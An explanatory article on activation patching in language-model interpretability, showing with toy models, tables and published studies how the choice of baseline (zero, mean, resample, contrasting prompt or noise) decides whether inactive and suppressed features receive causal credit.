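# How the choice of baseline in activation patching decides whether inactive features receive credit

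## What activation patching measures, and why a feature that stayed off can matter

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular output. The experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces one internal value with another, and measures how much the output changes. The technique is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe what trained networks compute in terms people can understand. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it.

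Activation patching overwrites part of a model's internal activity with a replacement value, called the *baseline*. The resulting change in the output is the *credit* that part receives. A part already at its baseline value gets no credit, because overwriting it changes nothing. On any one input, nearly all the interpretable units that researchers have found inside language models are at zero, so the baseline determines whether those units can be part of an explanation of the output. Some of them should be, because the output can depend on a unit staying off.

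### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. For each token in the prompt, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An *activation* is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes. A typical layer has *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron), which then transforms the information at each token separately using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

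It is hard to explain a model in terms of single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Circuit Tracing* that this probably happens because a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or learned units inside the network that each respond to a recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of a particular landmark. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. A *transcoder* reads the input of an MLP layer and reproduces the layer's output through sparse features, so it can replace the layer.

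Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they report that only around a hundred features are active per token. The rest have an activation of exactly zero because of a threshold. A feature adds up its positive and negative inputs. If the sum clears the threshold, the activation equals the sum. Otherwise the activation is zero, however far short the sum fell.

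A *circuit* is a collection of components or features that together produce one behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest such collection. Ameisen and colleagues draw their circuits as *attribution graphs*, one for each prompt. Each graph leaves out features that are inactive on its prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the output logits, and error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Its edges are the direct effects of these nodes on one another.

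### One experiment, step by step

A capable model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda use this example to show how an experimenter can locate the components that retrieve the answer. The Colosseum sentence is the *clean prompt*, the input whose output the experimenter wants to explain. The experimenter pairs it with a *contrasting prompt*, "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark. Two prompts that differ in one chosen respect form a *minimal pair*.

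1. Choose the activations to test, for example the outputs of the MLP layers.
2. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save those outputs. Researchers call this caching.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but when the computation reaches the chosen MLP layer, overwrite its output with the saved Louvre value. Every later layer now works from the altered value.
4. Compare the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" in this patched run with their values in an ordinary, unpatched Colosseum run.
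5. Repeat for each of the other MLP layers.

The patched output usually lies between the model's outputs for the Colosseum and the Louvre. A convenient measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". A layer's credit is the logit difference in the clean run minus the logit difference in the patched run. If overwriting one layer moves the output far towards "Paris", the answer depended on information about the landmark in that layer. If the logit difference hardly changes, replacing that layer's Colosseum value with its Louvre value had little effect by itself.

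The activations on the Colosseum prompt encode many things at once, including that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a fact about a location. The Louvre prompt changes only the landmark, so the experiment can detect only components that respond to that change. Heimersheim and Nanda show this effect by varying the contrast. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model stores the language of the prompt, but may miss the components that recall the fact, since these could be the same in both languages. Patching between two Colosseum prompts, one ending in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", finds the part that determines which attribute of the landmark the model recalls. The same layer can get high credit in one of these experiments and none in another.

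So each patching result answers a question of the form "compared with what?", and the baseline fills in the last word. The literature offers these candidates:

- the activation's value on a contrasting prompt, as above;
- zero (*zero ablation*);
- the activation's average over a chosen set of inputs, the reference distribution (*mean ablation*);
- its value on another input drawn from that distribution (*resample ablation*);
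- its value on a copy of the clean prompt to whose token representations the experimenter has added random noise;
- the starting point of a path along which a gradient method, such as integrated gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity to the activation.

### How an inactive feature can affect the output

The simplest way for an inactive feature to matter is through a negative weight. In *What is Missing?*, a study of image classifiers, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept to that image would lower the neuron's activation. They call this an encoded absence. They also show how to build such a neuron. A unit that detects the concept connects to it with a negative weight, and a separate source of positive input keeps it active when the concept is missing, so it responds to one thing in the absence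 of another.

Their example is a classifier that must tell an Irish setter from other dogs. The setter's snout and feet raise the score for "Irish setter", while the snout of another breed, such as a Sussex spaniel, would lower it. On a photograph of a setter, the spaniel-snout detector stays at zero and adds zero to the score. A tally of contributions therefore gives it no credit, although the score would have been lower had it been on. Hesse and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the fruit fly, which has neurons that respond when there is rightward motion and no leftward motion. These neurons let the fly tell an object moving right from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once.

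In the setter photograph, the spaniel detector is off because the picture contains no spaniel. A feature can also be off because another feature keeps it off. Suppose feature A is active and has a strong negative effect on feature B, which would block the output if it came on. A, the *suppressor*, keeps B off, so the output goes through. The "can't answer" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku may be an example of B, since features for familiar names appear to keep them off when one of those names is in the question.

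An explanation that lists only active features can miss A's effect on the output, because that effect may run entirely through B. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the strength of an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to its target. Since B's activation is zero, every edge leaving B has strength zero. The edge from A to B would be strongly negative, but the graph omits it because B is not a node.

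### Double prevention

Philosophers of causation call this double prevention, which Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, defines as A preventing B from preventing C. In the standard example, from Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, a fighter escorts a bomber to its target. An enemy interceptor takes off to shoot the bomber down, but the escort shoots the interceptor down first, and the bomber destroys the target. If the escort had stayed home, the target would have survived, but the escort never touched the target or helped the bomber drop its load.

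Philosophers disagree about whether the escort's shot counts as a cause of the explosion. Hall thinks the word "cause" covers two relations, *dependence* and *production*. One event depends on another if it would not have occurred without it, and one event produces another if it helps bring it about. The bombing depends on the escort's shot, but the shot did not produce it. Skow grants that intuitions vary from case to case, and argues that the best-known theoretical arguments against counting double prevention as causation succeed only against one variety, which he calls blocking double prevention.

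An experimenter does not need to settle that dispute, because activation patching measures dependence. The experimenter changes one thing and checks whether the output changes, no matter how many preventions lie in between. An edge in an attribution graph is closer to Hall's production, because it records what an active feature passes on, and a feature at zero passes on nothing. The parallel is loose, but it explains how a patching experiment and an attribution graph can disagree about a suppressor even when neither contains a mistake.

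### Causes and their contrasts

When we ask whether the escort's shot caused the explosion, we treat causation as a relation between two things. Schaffer's *Contrastive Causation* (2005) defends the view that it relates four: C rather than C* causes E rather than E*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also describes two more modest proposals, one that adds an alternative only to the effect and one that adds an alternative only to the cause. Schaffer intended his account for lawyers and judges, among others. Weber and De Bal's *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (2015) concludes that the four-place form is also useful in both of those sciences, for different reasons in each.

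Activation patching fits the form. C is the component's activation on the clean prompt, and C* is the baseline. E is the clean output, and E* is the output of the patched run. The experimenter picks C* and measures E*. Someone who reports that a layer "matters for the answer" without giving the baseline leaves C* unspecified.

Contrasts are especially helpful with absences. Suppose a gardener naps while the plants in his care die of thirst. His napping rather than watering them caused their death. The plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but hardly anyone would name her as a cause. The same counterfactual is true of both people, but watering was a realistic alternative for the gardener and a far-fetched one for the Queen. On Schaffer's account, context supplies these alternatives. In a model with millions of inactive features, many are like the Queen, in that they would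 have changed the output if something had switched them on. A baseline that switches them on gives them credit, however far-fetched that alternative is.

### Three ways for a feature to be off

Some inactive features are irrelevant because turning them on would not have changed the measured output. Which features are irrelevant depends on what the experiment measures. For example, a feature that would raise the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" by equal amounts would not change the difference between them, but it might substantially change the probability of "Rome".

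Other inactive features would have changed the output if they had been on, but nothing in the model is suppressing them. The spaniel-snout detector is one, and the Colosseum experiment probably contains another. If the model has a feature for the Louvre, that feature is at zero on the clean prompt and active on the contrasting one. Patching its Louvre value into the Colosseum run should push the answer towards "Paris", so the feature gets credit. As Schaffer would phrase it, the feature's being off rather than on favoured "Rome" rather than "Paris". That claim is true but explains little, because the clean prompt contained nothing about the Louvre to activate the feature.

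A suppressed feature, by contrast, gets enough input from the clean prompt to cross its threshold, but an active suppressor brings the total back below it. Removing the suppressor without changing the prompt turns the feature on. If the feature would then have blocked the output, this is double prevention, and a full account of the output has to mention both the suppressor and the feature it suppressed. A suppressed feature can also be irrelevant, if turning it on would have had no effect on the output.

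The recorded activation is zero in all of these cases. Hesse and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier method that describes neurons by their activations after a ReLU. A ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so a concept that inhibits the neuron looks the same as one that merely fails to activate it. They raise a similar objection to methods that label neurons with logical formulas such as "A and not B". There, "not B" means that the neuron's active regions don't overlap with the regions showing B in a set of test images, which doesn't prove that B lowers the activation.

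Telling the cases apart requires an intervention. Forcing the feature on, with the rest of the run unchanged, shows whether it could have affected the output. Disabling the suspected suppressor shows whether the feature would have been active without it. An ordinary patch of the feature does the first test only if the baseline is above zero. If the feature is also off on the contrasting prompt, the patch replaces zero with zero, and a suppressed feature that would have reversed the answer gets the same credit as an irrelevant one.

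## The rule that decides credit, worked through with numbers

If a component's activation on the clean prompt equals its baseline, patching it leaves the output unchanged, so its credit is exactly zero. This is why a feature that is off on both prompts gets no credit, and the same rule applies to active components.

### Why equal activations give zero credit

A language model computes its activations v1, v2 and so on, up to the output, in a fixed order, and each one depends only on the prompt and earlier activations. Suppose the experimenter patches one activation, vk, with a baseline equal to its value on the clean prompt.

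1. The activations before vk don't depend on vk, so they are the same in the patched run as in the clean run.
2. vk is the same in both runs, because the baseline equals its clean value.
3. The activation after vk comes from the same function with the same inputs, so it too is the same in both runs. The next one then also has the same inputs, and so on up to the output.

The two runs therefore produce the same output. Any measure computed from that output, such as a logit difference, a probability or whether the model refused, is also the same in both runs, so the clean value minus the patched value is zero.

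The proof also holds for nonlinear networks. It covers patching many components together, as long as each already has its baseline value. The network must have no feedback, so that later activations can't alter earlier ones, and no randomness, so that the same inputs always give the same result. A single pass through a language model normally meets both conditions.

Theorists of causation call this rule *composition*. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* lists it as an axiom. In its simplest form, it says that if W(u) = w and Y(u) = y, then Y_w(u) = y, where u is the input, W and Y are variables, and Y_w(u) is the value of Y when W is forced to w. Halpern's full version allows for other interventions, so the rule also holds in a run already patched elsewhere. In *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), Galles and Pearl argued that models without feedback need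 only one other axiom, that a variable forced to a value takes that value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a causal model of this kind. The prompt sets the starting conditions, the activations are the variables, and a patch replaces the function that computes one activation with a constant.

A closely related principle in medicine, the "consistency rule", has been disputed. A patient who chose to take a drug may fare differently from one whose doctor insisted on it, if the insistence has effects of its own. Cole and Frangakis, and separately VanderWeele, concluded that the rule is an assumption that excludes such effects. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* argues instead that it is a theorem. Patching leaves less room for this dispute, because later layers receive the same number whether the network computed it or the experimenter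 inserted it.

The rule also gives experimenters a simple way to test their code. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) uses composition to judge networks that generate counterfactual images. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) describes the usual procedure, a null intervention, which sets variables to the values they already have and measures how much the result differs from the original. The equivalent in activation patching is to save a component's clean activation and patch it back into the same clean run. Any credit beyond rounding error indicates a bug or a mismatch between the two runs.

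Sparse features make it easy to create a mismatch between the clean and patched runs. A transcoder reproduces an MLP layer imperfectly, so inserting one changes the model's output even without a patch. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. If the patched run uses the transcoder and the clean run doesn't, an inactive feature can be credited with an effect that the transcoder's error caused. Ameisen and colleagues add the error back for each prompt, which makes the unpatched outputs match exactly.

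### What follows for inactive features

An inactive feature has a clean activation of zero, so zero ablation doesn't change it, and it can gain credit only from a non-zero baseline. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses "counterfactual" for any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input. By that definition, zeroing an inactive feature isn't a counterfactual.

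Mueller also notes that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. The exception makes sense for active features, since they would be zero on most inputs. An inactive feature is already at its default, so zeroing it gives no information about it.

Active components can get zero credit in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that marks the subject as a political leader, when the experimenter patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". On the Merkel prompt, zero ablation could credit this component but would not credit a feature that is active only on the Biden prompt. Patching in activations from the Biden prompt could do the reverse.

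### A toy model with one suppressor

The toy model below is constructed for illustration. Its outline follows the "can't answer" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its numbers come from no real network. It has three quantities:

- K is 1 if the prompt asks about a known name, and 0 otherwise.
- R = ReLU(1 − 2K) is a "can't answer" feature.
- A = 3 − 4R is the answer score. A higher score favours answering over refusing.

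The constant 1 turns R on by default. A known name subtracts 2, leaving −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so K suppresses R. On a clean prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, K = 1, R = 0 and A = 3. On a prompt about an unknown name, K = 0, R = 1 and A = −1.

If the experimenter replaces R with a baseline b, the answer score becomes 3 − 4b. R's credit is the drop in score, 3 − (3 − 4b) = 4b. The table gives the result for six choices of b. Two of its rows use the mixed set, a reference distribution in which R is 1 on the 20% of prompts with unknown names and so averages 0.2.

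| Baseline for R | Value that replaces R | A after the patch | R's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean over the mixed set | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean over known names only | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Resampling from the mixed set | 1 on one draw in five, otherwise 0 | −1 or 3 | 4 on one draw in five, otherwise 0; 0.8 on average |
| Contrasting prompt with an unknown name | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Contrasting prompt with another known name | 0 | 3 | 0 |

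R's credit ranges from 0 to 4, although the network, the clean prompt and the measured output are the same in every row. R lowers the answer score, but its credit of 4 is positive because it measures the effect of R being off. The score is 4 points higher with R at 0 than with R at 1.

The 0.8 for mean ablation depends on the reference distribution as well as the network. If a share p of the prompts contain unknown names, the mean of R is p and R's credit is 4p. If only 1% of the prompts contain unknown names, the credit falls to 0.04, and an experimenter who keeps only components above a cut-off would probably discard R.

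Researchers studying how a model recalls facts have good reason to use only facts that the model gets right, so they can easily build a reference distribution with no unknown names by accident. McGrath and colleagues used such prompts to measure the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model, and took their replacement activations from 15 other prompts in the same dataset. They patched whole layers and weren't looking for inactive features. But if that model had a "can't answer" feature, it would probably have been off on all 15 prompts, so resampling it would have given it no credit.

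The credit from resampling also depends on which prompts are drawn. A single draw gives R a credit of either 4 or 0, rather than the average of 0.8. With 15 draws from the mixed set, the chance that none contains an unknown name is 3.5%. If only 1% of the names in the set are unknown, that chance rises to 86%. McGrath and colleagues found substantial variation between replacement prompts and concluded that resample ablation needs a reasonably large sample.

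Some papers calculate credit differently from the table. McGrath and colleagues subtract the clean output from the patched one, so R's credit of 4 would appear as −4. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patch clean activations into the run on the contrasting prompt and measure how much performance they restore. A component with the same activation on both prompts gets zero credit with this method too.

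### Where the mean and resampling disagree

Mean ablation and resampling both give R an average credit of 0.8 because A is a straight-line function of R, so computing A at the average R gives the same result as averaging A over the draws of R. The two methods can give different credits when the measured output has a threshold.

Suppose the model refuses whenever R exceeds 0.5, and the experimenter counts refusals instead of recording A. Mean ablation over the mixed set puts R at 0.2, so the model never refuses. Resampling puts R at 1 on one draw in five, so the model refuses in 20% of draws. Mean ablation therefore suggests that R being off made no difference to whether the model answered, while resampling suggests that it did.

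When 60% of names are unknown, the error reverses. The mean of R is 0.6, so mean ablation makes the model refuse every time, while resampling makes it refuse in 60% of draws. In effect, mean ablation tests a prompt that is partly about a known name and partly about an unknown one, and the toy example contains no such prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this kind of yes-or-no measure can make a component that contributes substantially look unimportant, because its contribution alone doesn't cross the threshold. For exploratory work they recommend continuous measures such as the logit difference. In the toy example, the continuous measure is the answer score A, and mean ablation does detect R using A.

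### A non-zero baseline is not enough

When the experimenter counted refusals, R had a non-zero baseline of 0.2 and still got no credit. An inactive feature needs a non-zero baseline to get credit, but that isn't sufficient, because patching in the baseline must also change the measured output. The output may stay the same because the change in the feature is below a later threshold, because the output doesn't use the feature, or because two of the change's effects cancel.

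Cancellation can happen even when every step in the chain from the feature to the output has an effect. Mueller illustrates this with an example from Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

The same thing can happen in a small network. Let B be 1 if there is a boulder and 0 otherwise. The signal to duck is D = B, and the hiker's survival is S = 1 − ReLU(B − D). On a prompt without a boulder, B = 0, D = 0 and S = 1. If the experimenter patches B to 1, D also becomes 1, and S stays at 1. The inactive feature B therefore gets zero credit, even though its baseline is non-zero and patching it switches on D, which can affect survival.

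### Crediting the suppressor but not the suppressed feature

Zero ablation can detect R's suppressor, K. Setting K to 0 on the Michael Jordan prompt removes the suppression, so R rises to 1 and A falls from 3 to −1, giving K a credit of 4. Zero-ablating R on the same prompt still gives R a credit of 0. An explanation based on these two results would attribute a 4-point increase in the answer score to recognising the name and would leave out the "can't answer" feature.

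Both credits are correct, but we can't tell from them how K affects the score. McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's total effect, which includes everything that follows from changing it, from its direct effect, which travels only along the direct path to the output. K's total effect is 4, but its direct effect is zero, because A stays at 3 if the experimenter sets K to 0 while holding R at 0.

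In a second hypothetical network, K feeds the score directly, through A = 4K − 1, and R has no outgoing connections. This network has the same answer score as the toy for both known and unknown names. Zero-ablating K gives a credit of 4 in both networks, and zero-ablating R gives 0 in both, so zero ablation of one component at a time doesn't distinguish them. But forcing R on to make the model refuse when the name is known would lower the score from 3 to −1 in the toy and leave it at 3 in the second network.

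Mean ablation over the mixed set credits the suppressed feature, R, but misses the suppressor, K, which is the reverse of zero ablation. K averages 0.8 over that set. Replacing K with 0.8 gives R = ReLU(1 − 1.6), which is still 0, so A stays at 3 and K gets no credit. R gets a credit of 0.8, as the table shows. Patching from a prompt with an unknown name gives K and R a credit of 4 each, and so does resampling whenever it draws such a prompt.

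An attribution graph would show neither R nor K's effect through it, so the constant 3 would appear to account for the whole score.

### What the toy leaves out

The toy has one suppressor, but in a real model a second one might keep R off after the experimenter removes the first. R is also the toy's only route from K to the answer score. Mueller cites a result that, in a chain of three components, the last depends on the first if the first can produce every value of the middle one and every path to the last runs through the middle one. The toy meets both conditions for the values 0 and 1. Mueller doubts that neurons, attention heads or sparse features often meet them, because many other components influence each of them and the paths around any one of them multiply with every layer.

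The experimenter also knows in advance that R, the "can't answer" feature, exists, what it does and what keeps it off. Ameisen and colleagues had to consider tens of millions of inactive features, and could not have used any of the calculations above to work out which one to patch.

Finally, no later layer in the toy compensates for a patch. McGrath and colleagues found this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model and named it the Hydra effect. In one example, they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the attention heads in layer 20 made up for part of the lost contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70% of the original component's contribution. If a later layer in the toy made up the same share of the drop in A, R's credit would fall from 4 to 1.2.

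These complications could change any of the non-zero credits in the table, but not the zeros. When the baseline equals R's clean activation, patching leaves the inputs to every later layer unchanged, so there is no loss for those layers to compensate for.

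## Choosing the contrasting prompt

When an experimenter patches from a contrasting prompt, a feature that is inactive on the clean prompt can get credit only if the contrasting prompt activates it. The two main aims of published advice on choosing this prompt are to isolate one property of the input and to keep the model's activations realistic. Both aims favour prompts that closely resemble the clean one, and a feature that is inactive on the clean prompt is often inactive on similar prompts too.

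### Why a second prompt is usually better than ablation

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend contrasting prompts over zero and mean ablation, mainly because only components that respond to the edited property then get credit. They add that activations from another prompt tend to keep the model closer to its normal states than ablation does.

If the contrasting prompt closely matches the original, the patch can miss features that both prompts share, as in the earlier example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". That patch would miss the component that marks the subject as a political leader. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it would also miss any feature for "the answer is a country", because the answers, "Germany" and "America", are both countries. Without that feature, the model might have continued the first prompt with "her party".

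A different contrast can reveal the country feature. "Angela Merkel is the author of" calls for a book title, so the country feature would probably be off, and patching in its value of zero would show whether the answer depended on it. However, this contrast would give exactly zero credit to the features active at Merkel's name. A language model computes the activations at each token from that token and the ones before it, so the activations before the first changed word are identical on both prompts.

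*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates the effect in a tiny model whose algorithm is known because its weights were compiled from a short program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. It uses one connection only for information about token positions, which doesn't vary between inputs. Zero ablation destroys that information, so a circuit tested this way must include the connection. Patching in the connection's value from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

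### What each change to the prompt traces

Heimersheim and Nanda's longest example uses the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a capable model completes with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The table lists the changes Heimersheim and Nanda suggest to this prompt and what each one traces. The last column adds what each change leaves unchanged.

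| Change to the clean prompt | Names in the contrasting prompt | What patching traces | What is the same in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the names but keep the pattern | Alice and Bob … Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves | The first name repeats, and the answer is the second name |
| Repeat the other name | John and Mary … Mary | The indirect object's name and its position | The names in the first sentence, and the fact that one of them repeats |
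| Swap the two names throughout | Mary and John … Mary | The indirect object's name, but not its position | The first name repeats, and the answer is the second name |
| Break the repetition | John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name repeats at all | The names in the first sentence |
| Change all the names and break the repetition | Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the components relevant to the task | The rest of the wording |

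All of these prompts call for a name as the next word. A feature that makes the model produce a name, without determining which one, could have the same activation on all of them. It would then receive no credit in any row.

The contrasting prompts in the rows also differ in which inactive features can receive credit. Suppose the model has a feature that activates when no name has repeated and lowers the model's confidence in which name to output. The feature is off on the clean prompt because John appears twice. The first three contrasting prompts also repeat a name, so the feature stays off and gets no credit. The last two activate the feature, so it can receive credit.

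Heimersheim and Nanda recommend different changes to the prompt at different stages of research. They recommend small changes for exploration, when the experimenter patches components one at a time to find out what each does, because small changes narrow down what a component responds to. Their example is an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. If the experimenter replaces both words with random ones and patches the resulting activations into the clean run, the head and the neuron both get credit, but the result doesn't show which word each depends on. If the experimenter replaces only "Peace", the head still copies "Nobel" and gets no credit, so it must depend on "Nobel".

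An experimenter confirming a proposed circuit wants to know whether it is missing anything. To test this, they replace everything outside the circuit with activations from contrasting prompts and check that the model still behaves as before. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using a wide range of contrasting prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to track.

### Swapping words or adding noise

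An experimenter can also create a contrast without writing a second prompt, by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key words of the clean prompt. Meng and colleagues popularised this method in 2022. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, by Zhang and Nanda, compares it with swapping the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token representations, and measured how much of the original answer came back when they restored clean activations.

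Zhang and Nanda's first experiment used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 49%. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject's name. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls the fact, but with swapped words the peak was barely visible. When they varied the number of neighbouring layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words.

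On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Zhang and Nanda found that swapping the numbers produced a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that noise exaggerates the result. The choice of contrast can change where a computation appears to happen, but these results don't show which location is right.

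Their second experiment had a better standard for comparison, because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John" in 500 prompts, either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", and looked for attention heads with unusually large effects. The two methods identified different heads. For example, when they measured the probability of the correct name, replacing the name identified one of the three heads that copy the name into the answer, while adding noise identified none.

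Noise also gave one head's effect the wrong sign. Head 0.10, in the model's first layer, detects that "John" has appeared before, and Wang and colleagues' evidence indicates that it helps the model answer correctly. With noise, restoring its clean activation appeared to make the answer worse. This reversal was clearest when Zhang and Nanda measured probability or the overall difference in the model's predictions, weaker with the logit difference, and absent when they swapped words instead of adding noise. The head reads the noisy representation directly, and noise largely removed its usual attention to the first "John".

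Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms by creating inputs unlike anything in its training. The attention of the heads that copy the name gives some support to this. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After a swap they showed the same pattern with the names reversed, but after noise they divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally direct the copying heads, they recovered the full logit difference in the swapped run but only 49% of it in the noisy run. They call this evidence tentative.

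"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends swapping words whenever possible, and considers noise an alternative when no similar word exists or the two prompts can't be aligned token by token. It also recommends changing different words in turn, because the choice of word affects which heads are found. Replacing the second "John" missed at least two of the three name-copying heads. Replacing the first "John" and "Mary" with random names let most of the paper's methods find all three, but none found the heads that direct them.

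### What later work found

Zhang and Nanda tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in a model with 8 billion parameters, whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a particular three-word Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues disrupted the phrase by replacing its token representations with either noise or those of common English words such as "the" and "of". They then restored clean activations at the last token of the prompt and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

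Noise and common words gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other at layers 7, 15 and 31. At layer 3, however, restoring the activation recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. Kulumba and colleagues think that noise damaged the phrase's other tokens so badly that later attention heads could no longer use them. They read the model's outputs under noise and found that 6 out of 10 were degenerate text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code.

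Kulumba and colleagues found the same main features in their circuit with both methods, so noise doesn't always lead to the wrong mechanism. They say that noise inflates recovery in the early layers, but their figures for layer 3 show the opposite, so it is safer to conclude that noise can distort the size of an effect in either direction. They recommend checking any method of corruption against an alternative.

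Researchers still use noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it, at the same strength Zhang and Nanda used, to models that send each token through only some of their sub-networks.

Noise has a further disadvantage for inactive features because it represents no specific alternative to the original prompt. If the contrasting prompt asks about an unknown person, the experimenter can predict that a "can't answer" feature should turn on. Noise may turn on unrelated features or leave the relevant one off, and the experimenter has no description of the altered input to help tell these outcomes apart.

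### How a minimal pair can hide a suppressed feature

In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, swapping words keeps the activations realistic because the contrasting prompts come from the same distribution as the clean ones. But if a feature is off on every prompt in that distribution, it is off on both sides of every pair, so patching gives it no credit however many pairs of the same kind are added.

Suppose the clean prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the experimenter wants to know why the model answers instead of saying it doesn't know. If the contrasting prompt names another famous athlete, such as Roger Federer, the model's "can't answer" feature gets no credit, as in the toy model, because the model recognises both names and the feature is off for both. An invented name such as "Michael Batkin" is a better choice because it may turn the feature on.

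Famous names are also easier to use in practice. The two prompts in each of Zhang and Nanda's pairs must have the same number of tokens, so that each patched activation goes to the matching position. Tokenizers usually keep common names whole and split rare ones into pieces, so an experimenter who wants an unfamiliar name may have to try several invented ones to find one of the right length.

A pair can also be too minimal. Take the toy model from the previous section, in which R is the "can't answer" feature and K is 1 for a known name. Now add a second suppressor, D, which is 1 if the prompt includes a document that states the answer:

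- R = ReLU(1 − 2K − 2D)
- A = 3 − 4R, where A is the answer score, as before

The clean prompt asks about Michael Jordan and includes a short biography, so K = 1, D = 1, R = 0 and A = 3.

| Contrasting prompt | K | D | R | R's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown name, document kept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known name, document removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown name, document removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

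The first two contrasts each change one thing, as a minimal pair should, and in both the remaining suppressor keeps R off. An experimenter who used only these pairs would conclude that R doesn't matter. Changing both things at once gives R a credit of 4. Even then, patching K or D alone has no effect, because the other still suppresses R, so the experimenter has to patch both together to see their effect.

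Active components can go uncredited in the same way. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) studied small models trained on Python code. In one task, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, although the name differs from pair to pair. Patching within a pair therefore completely misses the part of the circuit that copies the variable's name to the end of the prompt. In early experiments, circuits got good scores more easily with patching than with mean ablation, but were less satisfying on inspection. Mean ablation produced much more complete circuits because it averages over many variable names.

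### Why a final test can miss the same feature

Even a wide set of contrasting prompts, which is meant to catch what exploration missed, can miss the same features. Heimersheim and Nanda advise varying everything in the *proposed* circuit, but a feature that exploration never found isn't in it. Suppose an experimenter studying the original toy model, without D, proposes a circuit that contains K but not R, and tests it on hundreds of contrasting prompts about famous athletes, scientists and politicians. In every test, R's replacement value is zero, so the answer score stays at 3 and the circuit passes. A single prompt about an unknown person would turn R on and show that the circuit is incomplete.

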